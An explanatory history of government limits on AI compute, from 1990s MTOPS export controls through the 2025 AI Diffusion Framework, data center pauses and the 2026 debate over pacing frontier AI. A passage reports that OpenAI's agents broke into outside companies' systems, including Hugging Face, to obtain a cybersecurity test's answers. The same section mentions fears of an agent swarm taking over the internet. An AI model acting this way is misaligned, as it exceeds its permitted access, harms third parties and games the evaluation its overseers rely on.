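The United States and its allies controlled exports of powerful computers because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the system the Clinton administration introduced in January 1996, American companies could sell freely to close allies and hardly at all to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Exports to a middle group, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian ones.

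Ordinary computers soon reached the thresholds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. The administration announced a single threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for military and civilian buyers in August 2000, and raised it to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President Bush announced an increase to 190,000. The civilian threshold had risen 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

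Manufacturers argued that they would lose sales to foreign rivals if the government controlled machines that anyone could buy, and officials had little hope of tracking millions of office computers. A buyer could also link several slower machines to do the work of a fast one. Congress was more cautious, and in 1997 it required the president to justify any increase in the threshold for the middle group and then wait 180 days, a long wait when the threshold was doubling every fifteen months. It later cut the wait to 60 days.

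The MTOPS threshold was a fixed number, but officials kept raising it to stay above mass-market computers, so in practice it worked like a relative threshold. It didn't limit a country's total computing power, because a country could buy as many machines below the threshold as it could afford. Anyone who remembered this history in 2023 had good reason to expect that the 10^26 threshold would need raising too.

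### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Framework

The American chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 mainly targeted China. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which applied worldwide and added limits on quantity. Sales to 18 close allies and partners would face no restrictions (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). China, Russia and about twenty other countries would remain largely cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, would get a quota.

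The quotas were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country with a quota could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could get double that quota. Colossus 2 now has thirty times the basic quota for a country.

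Companies that met strict security standards could get a separate allowance as "national validated end users". The text of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets out the allowance as a rising schedule, which applied to each company in each country where it had approval:

| Period | Most a company could have installed in one country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100 chips |
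|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

This schedule limits growth in the stock of computing power. The allowance triples in the first year and grows 2.7-fold in the second, a little slower than the 3.3-fold yearly growth of the world's stock. The schedule also deals with several problems that make growth limits hard to write. Every company gets the same allowance whatever it owned before, so officials don't need a baseline for each one and newcomers don't face a lower limit than the market leader. Companies would report their chips twice a year and let inspectors check their records on site. Those that broke the rules could lose their status and be refused further chips.

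The rule specified that the figures were for chips installed by a given quarter, and that a company could replace chips that had failed or been sold. Commerce Department officials had evidently worked out how to count chips under a growth limit.

### How a quota limits growth

The country quota instead fixed a quantity of imports and ignored chips that had arrived before 2025, so it limited proportional growth much more in countries that already had many chips. With a quota of 50,000 over the period, a country that started with 10,000 equivalent chips could reach 60,000, or six times its original stock. A country that started with 100,000 could reach only 150,000, or 1.5 times its original stock.

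If the seller repeats the quota each year, the buyer's percentage growth falls. A buyer that starts with 50,000 chips and may add 50,000 a year can double its stock in the first year, then increase it by half, then by a third. The twofold limit on training runs described earlier permits a larger absolute increase every year, so a regulator who wanted growth to level off would prefer the quota.

Both kinds of limit work only if the buyer can't get chips elsewhere. That was a reasonable assumption about the best AI chips in early 2025, although smuggling and China's own chip industry weakened it. A quota, like a limit on raw training compute, also leaves the buyer free to get more from each chip through better methods.

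The national quotas did not count orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that they also did not count chips that went to validated companies, and gave the Emirati company G42 as an example of a firm that could apply for validation. A country with three validated companies could have hosted close to a million more chips by 2027. The framework therefore controlled who held large amounts of compute more tightly than how much any one country had.

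### A compute ceiling outside the allied countries

Large cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment. Companies with this status could place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

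These shares did not limit growth. If anything, they gave companies a reason to expand at home, because a larger total allowed more chips abroad. A company with the equivalent of a million chips could put 70,000 of them in the Emirates. To put 140,000 there, it could double its total to two million, and nothing in the rule stopped it from building the extra capacity in Texas.

The framework also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Tech Monitor reports that the control began at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the 2023 reporting rule. Exporting these weights required a license, with exceptions for American and allied companies that stored them securely. Officials would normally refuse licenses for companies based anywhere else.

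Validated companies faced another restriction, which is probably the closest the United States has come to a legal compute ceiling. Without permission, they couldn't train a model covered by the weights control anywhere outside the United States and its 18 partners, even in their own data centers. They also couldn't rent out computing power to train one for a customer based outside that group. An American cloud company planning a closed model of 2×10^26 operations would have needed permission to train it in Abu Dhabi, but would only have had to report the run if it took place in Virginia.

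The drafters needed a rule on training because the chip quotas alone could not have prevented a training run of 10^26 operations. At the per-chip speed in the EU's worked example, 50,000 H100s would complete that many operations in about 47 days. A company with the full allowance of 320,000 would need just over a week.

The threshold was also designed to rise as open models improved. The control did not apply to a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best openly published model. If someone published a model whose abilities took 3×10^26 operations to reproduce, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 would be exempt, since foreigners could already download something better. This relative threshold appeared in an American regulation fifteen months after the executive order had settled on a fixed number, so the regulation's drafters were clearly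 able to write a more complicated rule.

Validated companies could still let foreign customers use models and rent computing power for inference. The Commerce Department's text would prohibit this only "if equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources". The drafters had therefore imagined a domestic restriction on inference, if only to promise that foreign customers wouldn't be treated worse, but they did not propose one.

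The White House justified the rule partly by warning that powerful AI systems in the wrong hands could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support offensive cyber operations. It addressed that danger by controlling who had access to the systems. In the same announcement, it said that the rule would keep "frontier training at home" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". A government with those aims wants to slow other countries' access to compute while its own companies expand.

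### Withdrawal, and the controls of 2026

The quotas never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The formal repeal seems to have taken another year and a half. An investor newsletter reported it in December 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The framework is therefore good evidence that officials could design a growth limit, but it doesn't show whether one would have worked.

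The new administration used a quantity limit of its own for China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which it had previously kept from Chinese buyers. One condition capped the total processing performance of each chip model shipped to China at half of what American customers had received. The Chinese allowance would therefore grow in proportion to American purchases.

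That condition limits China's share but lets its absolute supply grow as fast as the American market. It resembles a relative threshold more than a growth limit, and it fits an administration that wanted to sell chips and stay ahead. It would not help a regulator worried about the overall speed of AI development, because the allowance grows fastest when the industry does.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls again in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to what it called "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. They also need a license to send advanced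 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but qualifying American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

The United States withdrew the quotas but still restricts foreign computing power, now even when a Chinese company only rents it. All these measures rest on export law, which lets the government block sales abroad for reasons of national security or foreign policy. A sale from Nvidia to a data center in Ohio isn't an export, so officials would have needed a different law to apply the numbers in the 2025 schedule to American companies at home.

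### Data centers, power and land

Other governments have restricted computing power inside their own borders, usually by withholding something that every data center needs. Singapore stopped releasing state land for new data centers in 2019. Existing data centers were already using about 7% of the country's electricity, and the government was concerned about energy, land and carbon emissions on a small island. It ended the pause in 2022 and began to ration growth. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators, chosen partly for their energy efficiency. In a 2024 plan, it promised at least 300 megawatts more, in addition to the roughly 1,400 already running.

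Singapore's rationing limits growth in the electrical power available to data centers, and it has lasted for years. Because it limits electricity rather than computation, Singapore's computing power can still grow as operators install more efficient chips. Much of the demand also moved to nearby Johor, Malaysia, where developers have since built one of the region's largest data center clusters.

Ireland restricted new data centers because of limits on its electricity grid. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, and many of them were around Dublin. In November 2021, the energy regulator, worried about blackouts, told the grid companies to judge new applications by location, by whether the site could generate its own power, and by whether it could cut its demand when supplies were short. The grid operator EirGrid then indicated that it did not expect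 to connect new data centers in the Dublin area until 2028. In December 2025, the regulator largely replaced this pause with a policy that lets data centers connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand.

New York's restriction is the most recent of the three, and the only one adopted after AI had become the main reason to build large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) explains that the order stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another department finishes studying the industry's effects. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

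This was narrower than the moratorium on large data centers that many news reports described. A project can go ahead if it needs only local permits, or if the state had declared its application complete before July 14. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the legislature had already passed a stricter bill. That bill would stop new permits for sites above 20 megawatts for a year and require new electricity and water rates, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul's office considered the bill too complicated to sign as it stood. In early December it had not yet reached the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

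According to the order, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid by May 2026, more than 8 of them in 2025 alone, and the state did not want households to pay for the upgrades. The study will cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a statement in which Hochul said that data centers threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources. The stated concerns did not include what the AI models in the data centers might do.

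The exemptions also suggest that New York's order was not meant to slow AI. The order exempts sites used mainly for research, and MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists among them Empire AI, a public consortium that provides AI computing power to the state's universities.

A 50-megawatt limit is also too high to prevent frontier-scale training by itself. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, a site just under the limit could run about 36,000 of them. At the speed in the EU's example, they would complete 10^26 operations in a little over two months. Developers can also build elsewhere, and the Associated Press noted that New York had not attracted the largest sites.

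| Place | When | What the authorities restricted | Main stated reasons | AI risk among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pause from 2019 to 2022, then rationed capacity | Land and approval for new data centers | Electricity, land, carbon emissions | No |
| Dublin area | From 2021; new policy in December 2025 | Grid connections | Security of electricity supply | No |
| New York | From July 14, 2026, until a study is finished | State environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more | Electricity bills, water, environment | No |

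New York's politics also show that even a local restriction is hard to pass. The Associated Press reported that at least a dozen states had considered moratoria, with little success. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. At the federal level, the Trump administration chose to make companies pay for power. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* records a pledge by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to cover the cost of the new generation their data centers need. Such payments can solve the problem of higher bills without limiting how much anyone builds, but they would not reduce risks from the models themselves.

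### Governments as builders

Many of the same governments were also trying to get more computing power built. The day after his administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build frontier AI data centers and have them running by the end of 2027. The two departments were to aim to have all construction permits in place by the end of 2025, and the Interior Department was to look for nearby land for clean power.

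The order defined a frontier AI data center as one that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that matched or surpassed the state of the art in either performance or computing resources. This standard rises as the state of the art advances, so a site that qualified in 2025 might not in 2028. The administration thus used a relative standard to decide which companies could get help building data centers, but a fixed one in its reporting rule for finished models.

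President Trump replaced the order in July 2025 with one that went further, offering faster federal permits to data center projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI. Under New York's order, a project half that size triggers a pause.

The European Union planned to expand compute alongside its 10^25 presumption. In April 2025 the Commission set out a program to help finance up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It aimed to raise €20 billion for them and to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. At the H100 speed in the Commission's worked example, one gigafactory could train a model to the 10^25 threshold in about two and a half days, so the program could lead to many more models that the Commission had to supervise.

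Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on the same day as the Diffusion Framework, set a target of expanding public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, so Britain could have met the target under a legal maximum of doubling every year, which would have allowed a 32-fold expansion. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow nearly 400-fold over the same period.

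The comparison isn't exact, because the British target covers public computing, not the largest private training run. Still, a government can want much more compute for its universities and companies without needing the compute used in frontier training runs to grow fivefold a year. A domestic growth limit would therefore be compatible with expansion programs, though politically awkward.

### What changes when the limit is domestic

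Each government restricted computing power by tightening a permission it already required, such as an export license, a grid connection approval or an environmental permit. Officials did not have to create a new system to do this. No country required permission to begin a training run, so a government that wanted to limit domestic compute growth would have had to introduce that requirement first.

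Who bore the costs also helps explain why governments adopted these limits but not limits on training. The Diffusion Framework would have mostly restricted foreign buyers, though American chip and cloud companies stood to lose sales, and the US government withdrew the rule before it took effect. The data center limits imposed costs on domestic businesses, but local people could see benefits such as lower bills or a more reliable grid. A limit on training would have imposed costs on some of a country's most valuable companies to reduce a risk that many voters and officials still considered speculative in 2023.

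These cases are strong evidence that governments can measure and ration computing power and are sometimes willing to, but weak evidence about whether a government could have maintained a limit on its own leading laboratories. The closest example, the Diffusion Framework, applied mostly abroad and came after all three original thresholds had been chosen. It shows that American officials could write a schedule for compute growth by January 2025, but not that anyone had one in mind in October 2023.

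In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which does not stop developers above its 10^26 compute threshold from training larger models. In July 2026, she paused permits for data centers where such models could be trained, to protect the grid and keep people's electricity bills down.

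## What governments answered when asked to slow AI down

Since March 2023, people have repeatedly asked governments to slow AI because of what the models might do, rather than how much electricity they use. Officials usually answered with voluntary promises, testing and summits, and sometimes with plans for more computing power. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began making such requests, but the answers changed less than one might expect.

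### The replies of 2023

The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain scale of capabilities. Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence*, published on OpenAI's website, that developers could agree, with the backing of an international body, to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year".

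That last suggestion would have limited growth in capability rather than compute. OpenAI published it on its website the same month its chief executive appeared before Congress, five months before President Biden's executive order and more than six months before the EU deal. An official who followed OpenAI's proposals at all closely could have read it, but none of the main official replies that year took it up.

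Most American officials talked about making products safe. Biden told his science advisers in April that companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. When reporters asked whether AI was dangerous, he said that remained to be seen. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired Altman's hearing, rejected a moratorium there, saying that the rest of the world wouldn't wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. He liked the idea of licensing, and in September he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included it, but Congress never enacted it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in June that innovation had to be Congress's "north star". In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks.

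The British government published a white paper on AI the same week that the pause letter made the news, and planned no new law at first. In October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate because it believed in innovation, and because nobody could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". A few days later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together, but did not agree to any limits.

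A dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied to the letter in April. They found some of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to call a global summit. In her annual speech that September, von der Leyen quoted a warning that AI might cause human extinction. In the same speech, she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models.

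In these replies, governments cited competition with other countries, economic benefit and lack of knowledge. Only the first is specifically a reason against slowing down, and it is much stronger against a national pause than an international one. Lack of knowledge is a reason to adopt something like a reporting threshold, because a government that doesn't understand a technology can sensibly start by making its developers answer questions. Sunak's argument therefore fits well with section 4.2 of Biden's order, even though Britain passed no such rule.

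The replies also treated slowing down as stopping. The pause letter's signatories had asked for a moratorium, and Blumenthal was answering that proposal. The letter raised the question of pace in public, but a moratorium was easy to refuse, and nobody in Blumenthal's position had to say whether twofold annual growth in compute would be acceptable if fivefold growth was not.

Dario Amodei has since defended the refusal. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which was one of the few companies that a pause would have stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He said the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for dangerous behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.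 This is a good objection to a six-month pause after which everything goes back to how it was. It is weaker against a growth limit, which would have given researchers more time with each later generation of models, including the ones Amodei now finds informative.

### A harder American line in 2025

The second Trump administration treated caution itself as a mistake. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its opening lines, as reproduced by Chiang, present "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance of the technology as a matter of national security. According to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, the plan's measures include removing regulations and considering how states regulate AI when awarding federal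 money. The plan also prioritizes national security testing and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

The plan addressed risk by assigning it to researchers and evaluators, but left the speed of development to the companies. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The administration had therefore already stated its position when the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures the next month for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and until the public supported building it.

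### A request from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had spotted and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already gone to the police. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Soon afterwards, he told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

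Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a later version with 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

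This request was much smaller than the one in 2023. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of them would have gone further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to a headline from The Information collected in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Only days earlier, according to the newsletter, nearly every major technology company had signed a different letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Strict control of frontier AI is hard to combine with free release of model weights, so the industry sent Washington two rather different messages within a week.

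The companies make a standard collective-action argument for involving government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals and doesn't make the world much safer, because the rivals carry on. If a neutral party can verify that everyone has slowed down, each company loses less ground and the slowdown improves safety more. Competition law is another obstacle, since companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

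IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning behind the request in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It found good evidence that AI was taking over more of AI research, but said it was much less clear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous the result would be. It still thought some preparation was worthwhile, partly because a disruptive surge in AI could provoke a political backlash and lead to badly designed rules, such as broad bans on data centers. What New York had done that same month made this a realistic concern.

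### Amodei's September plan and the White House accord

Amodei went further than the employees on September 12. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

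He said that pacing did not mean halting model training. He hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and he wanted researchers to spend that time on alignment, the problem of making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. His plan did not include a figure for compute.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said yes to the proposal within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

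The formal answer came on September 29, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not only systems that exceed human ability, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories included Musk, Huang, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google.

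Much of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each should set up four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
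- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

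The accord grants a weak form of the first step in Amodei's plan. It provides for an auditor who visits and reports, which is less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day, though Amodei later described the accord as advocating similar steps. It omits the second step. None of its four layers limits the rate of progress, capability or compute, so a company could satisfy all of them while training a model ten times larger every year. The layers are consistent with the promises that seven companies had made to the Biden White House in July 2023.

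The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". That morning he had promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He also backed building more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). His adviser David Sacks presented the matter as settled, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the agreement was "a start".

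Trump therefore answered the request for government coordination by leaving that coordination to the people who had asked for it. They had asked for help because each of them had reasons not to slow down alone, and the accord leaves those reasons in place. Newsweek's commentary, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), questioned whether morality was a sensible way to regulate such a technology and doubted that many people associate morality with corporate boardrooms.

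### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also block models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. He again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

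The remaining principle was a speed limit. A company that had trained a significantly better model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

Suppose a company's new model makes research s times faster, and the next model would take W days of research at the old speed. Without a rule, that research takes W/s days. If the company must wait w days before using the new model, it works at the old speed for w days and then at the new speed, for a total of w + (W − w)/s days. The wait therefore delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/s) days. A 60-day wait causes a 30-day delay if the new model doubles the speed of research, and a 54-day delay if it makes research ten times faster. The rule would barely slow a company whose models add little to its research, but the delay would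 approach the full wait as the models did more of the research.

An advantage of a waiting period is that it becomes more effective when methods suddenly improve, whereas a limit on raw compute becomes less effective. But a waiting period does not limit compute, so a company could comply fully and still increase the size of its training runs as fast as it could buy chips.

Anthropic also took steps on its own, which Amodei called experiments, not permanent commitments. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, but could use it for safety work immediately. It had delayed the first long training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted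 the delay and that Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate what these measures would achieve. Its model is speculative, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, stresses that the ranges are wide, but the comparison between measures is informative:

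| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days for the arrival of dangerous capabilities | Not estimated separately |

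In the last row, postponing a large training run by 42 days delays AI progress by two or three days if research continues in the meantime, because researchers keep finding improvements and put them into the run when it starts. Lifland thinks the figure is a slight underestimate. Even so, it is consistent with Barnett's catalog of innovations, which suggested that rules covering only the largest runs do little to slow the search for better methods.

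Lifland's group would instead cap the compute that companies use for AI research. The group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. Amodei appears to think that a domestic slowdown might be enough. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.

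### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposed a limit on capability itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in late November that companies compare models by perplexity, and on November 30 Altman and Brockman based a proposal on this idea. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

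Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

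A floor under perplexity is a promising alternative to a compute ceiling. Prediction error falls as training compute rises, so the two limits would work in much the same way, but the perplexity floor would also account for better methods. If researchers learned to reach the same perplexity with a third of the operations, a limit on operations would let them push perplexity lower, while the floor would stop them at the same level as before.

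Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2020 paper that popularized scaling laws, answered on December 4. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes current models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit would put its compute into reinforcement learning. The score also looks easy to game, since it depends on which text the examiners choose and how a model divides words into fragments, and a developer might deliberately train a model to predict slightly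 worse while keeping its skills.

Regulators would have this problem with any single number. Perplexity reflects improvements in first-stage training methods, which compute does not, but it also misses most of what happens after that stage. OpenAI's proposal also lacks details that a rule would need. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

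Few of the proposals, old or new, would limit compute directly:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | A limit on compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for six months | In effect, for the largest runs |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Yearly growth in frontier capability | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools | No |
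| Amodei, November 2026 | When new models may help build the next; models whose safeguards lag behind | No |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Capability, measured by perplexity | Only indirectly |
| AI Futures Project | Compute that companies use for AI research | Yes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large computing clusters and training runs | Yes |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go much further than the others. Its proposed treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, according to its *Summary* (2026). At the chip speed in the EU's worked example, 16 H100s would need about 40 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would act only by unanimous agreement, and a technical body would track chips and revise the compute thresholds. That body's director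 could change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence and includes no yearly allowance for compute growth.

Limits on capability and timing became more popular than limits on compute, partly because companies could see that reasoning models had weakened the link between the size of a training run and what the resulting model can do. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants to cap compute, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. But a company can also accept a limit on timing or capability and keep every data center it has ordered, so it is hard to tell whether companies favored these limits on their merits or out of self-interest.

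### The case against letting companies set the pace

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to shape rules in its own favor. The charge of regulatory capture has some substance. A limit at the frontier restricts the leading companies first, but it also protects them, because they keep their customers and data centers while newcomers must pass the same audits with less money. Companies that choose the measure will also tend to choose one on which they do well. OpenAI proposed perplexity and published its own scores, and Anthropic's chief scientist judged the measure inadequate within days, though both may be entirely sincere.

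Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it stays near the front and competitors copy its safety practices. That also means racing toward superintelligence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness and that federal law should leave states free to go further. But he objects that Amodei asserts in the essays, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI safe.

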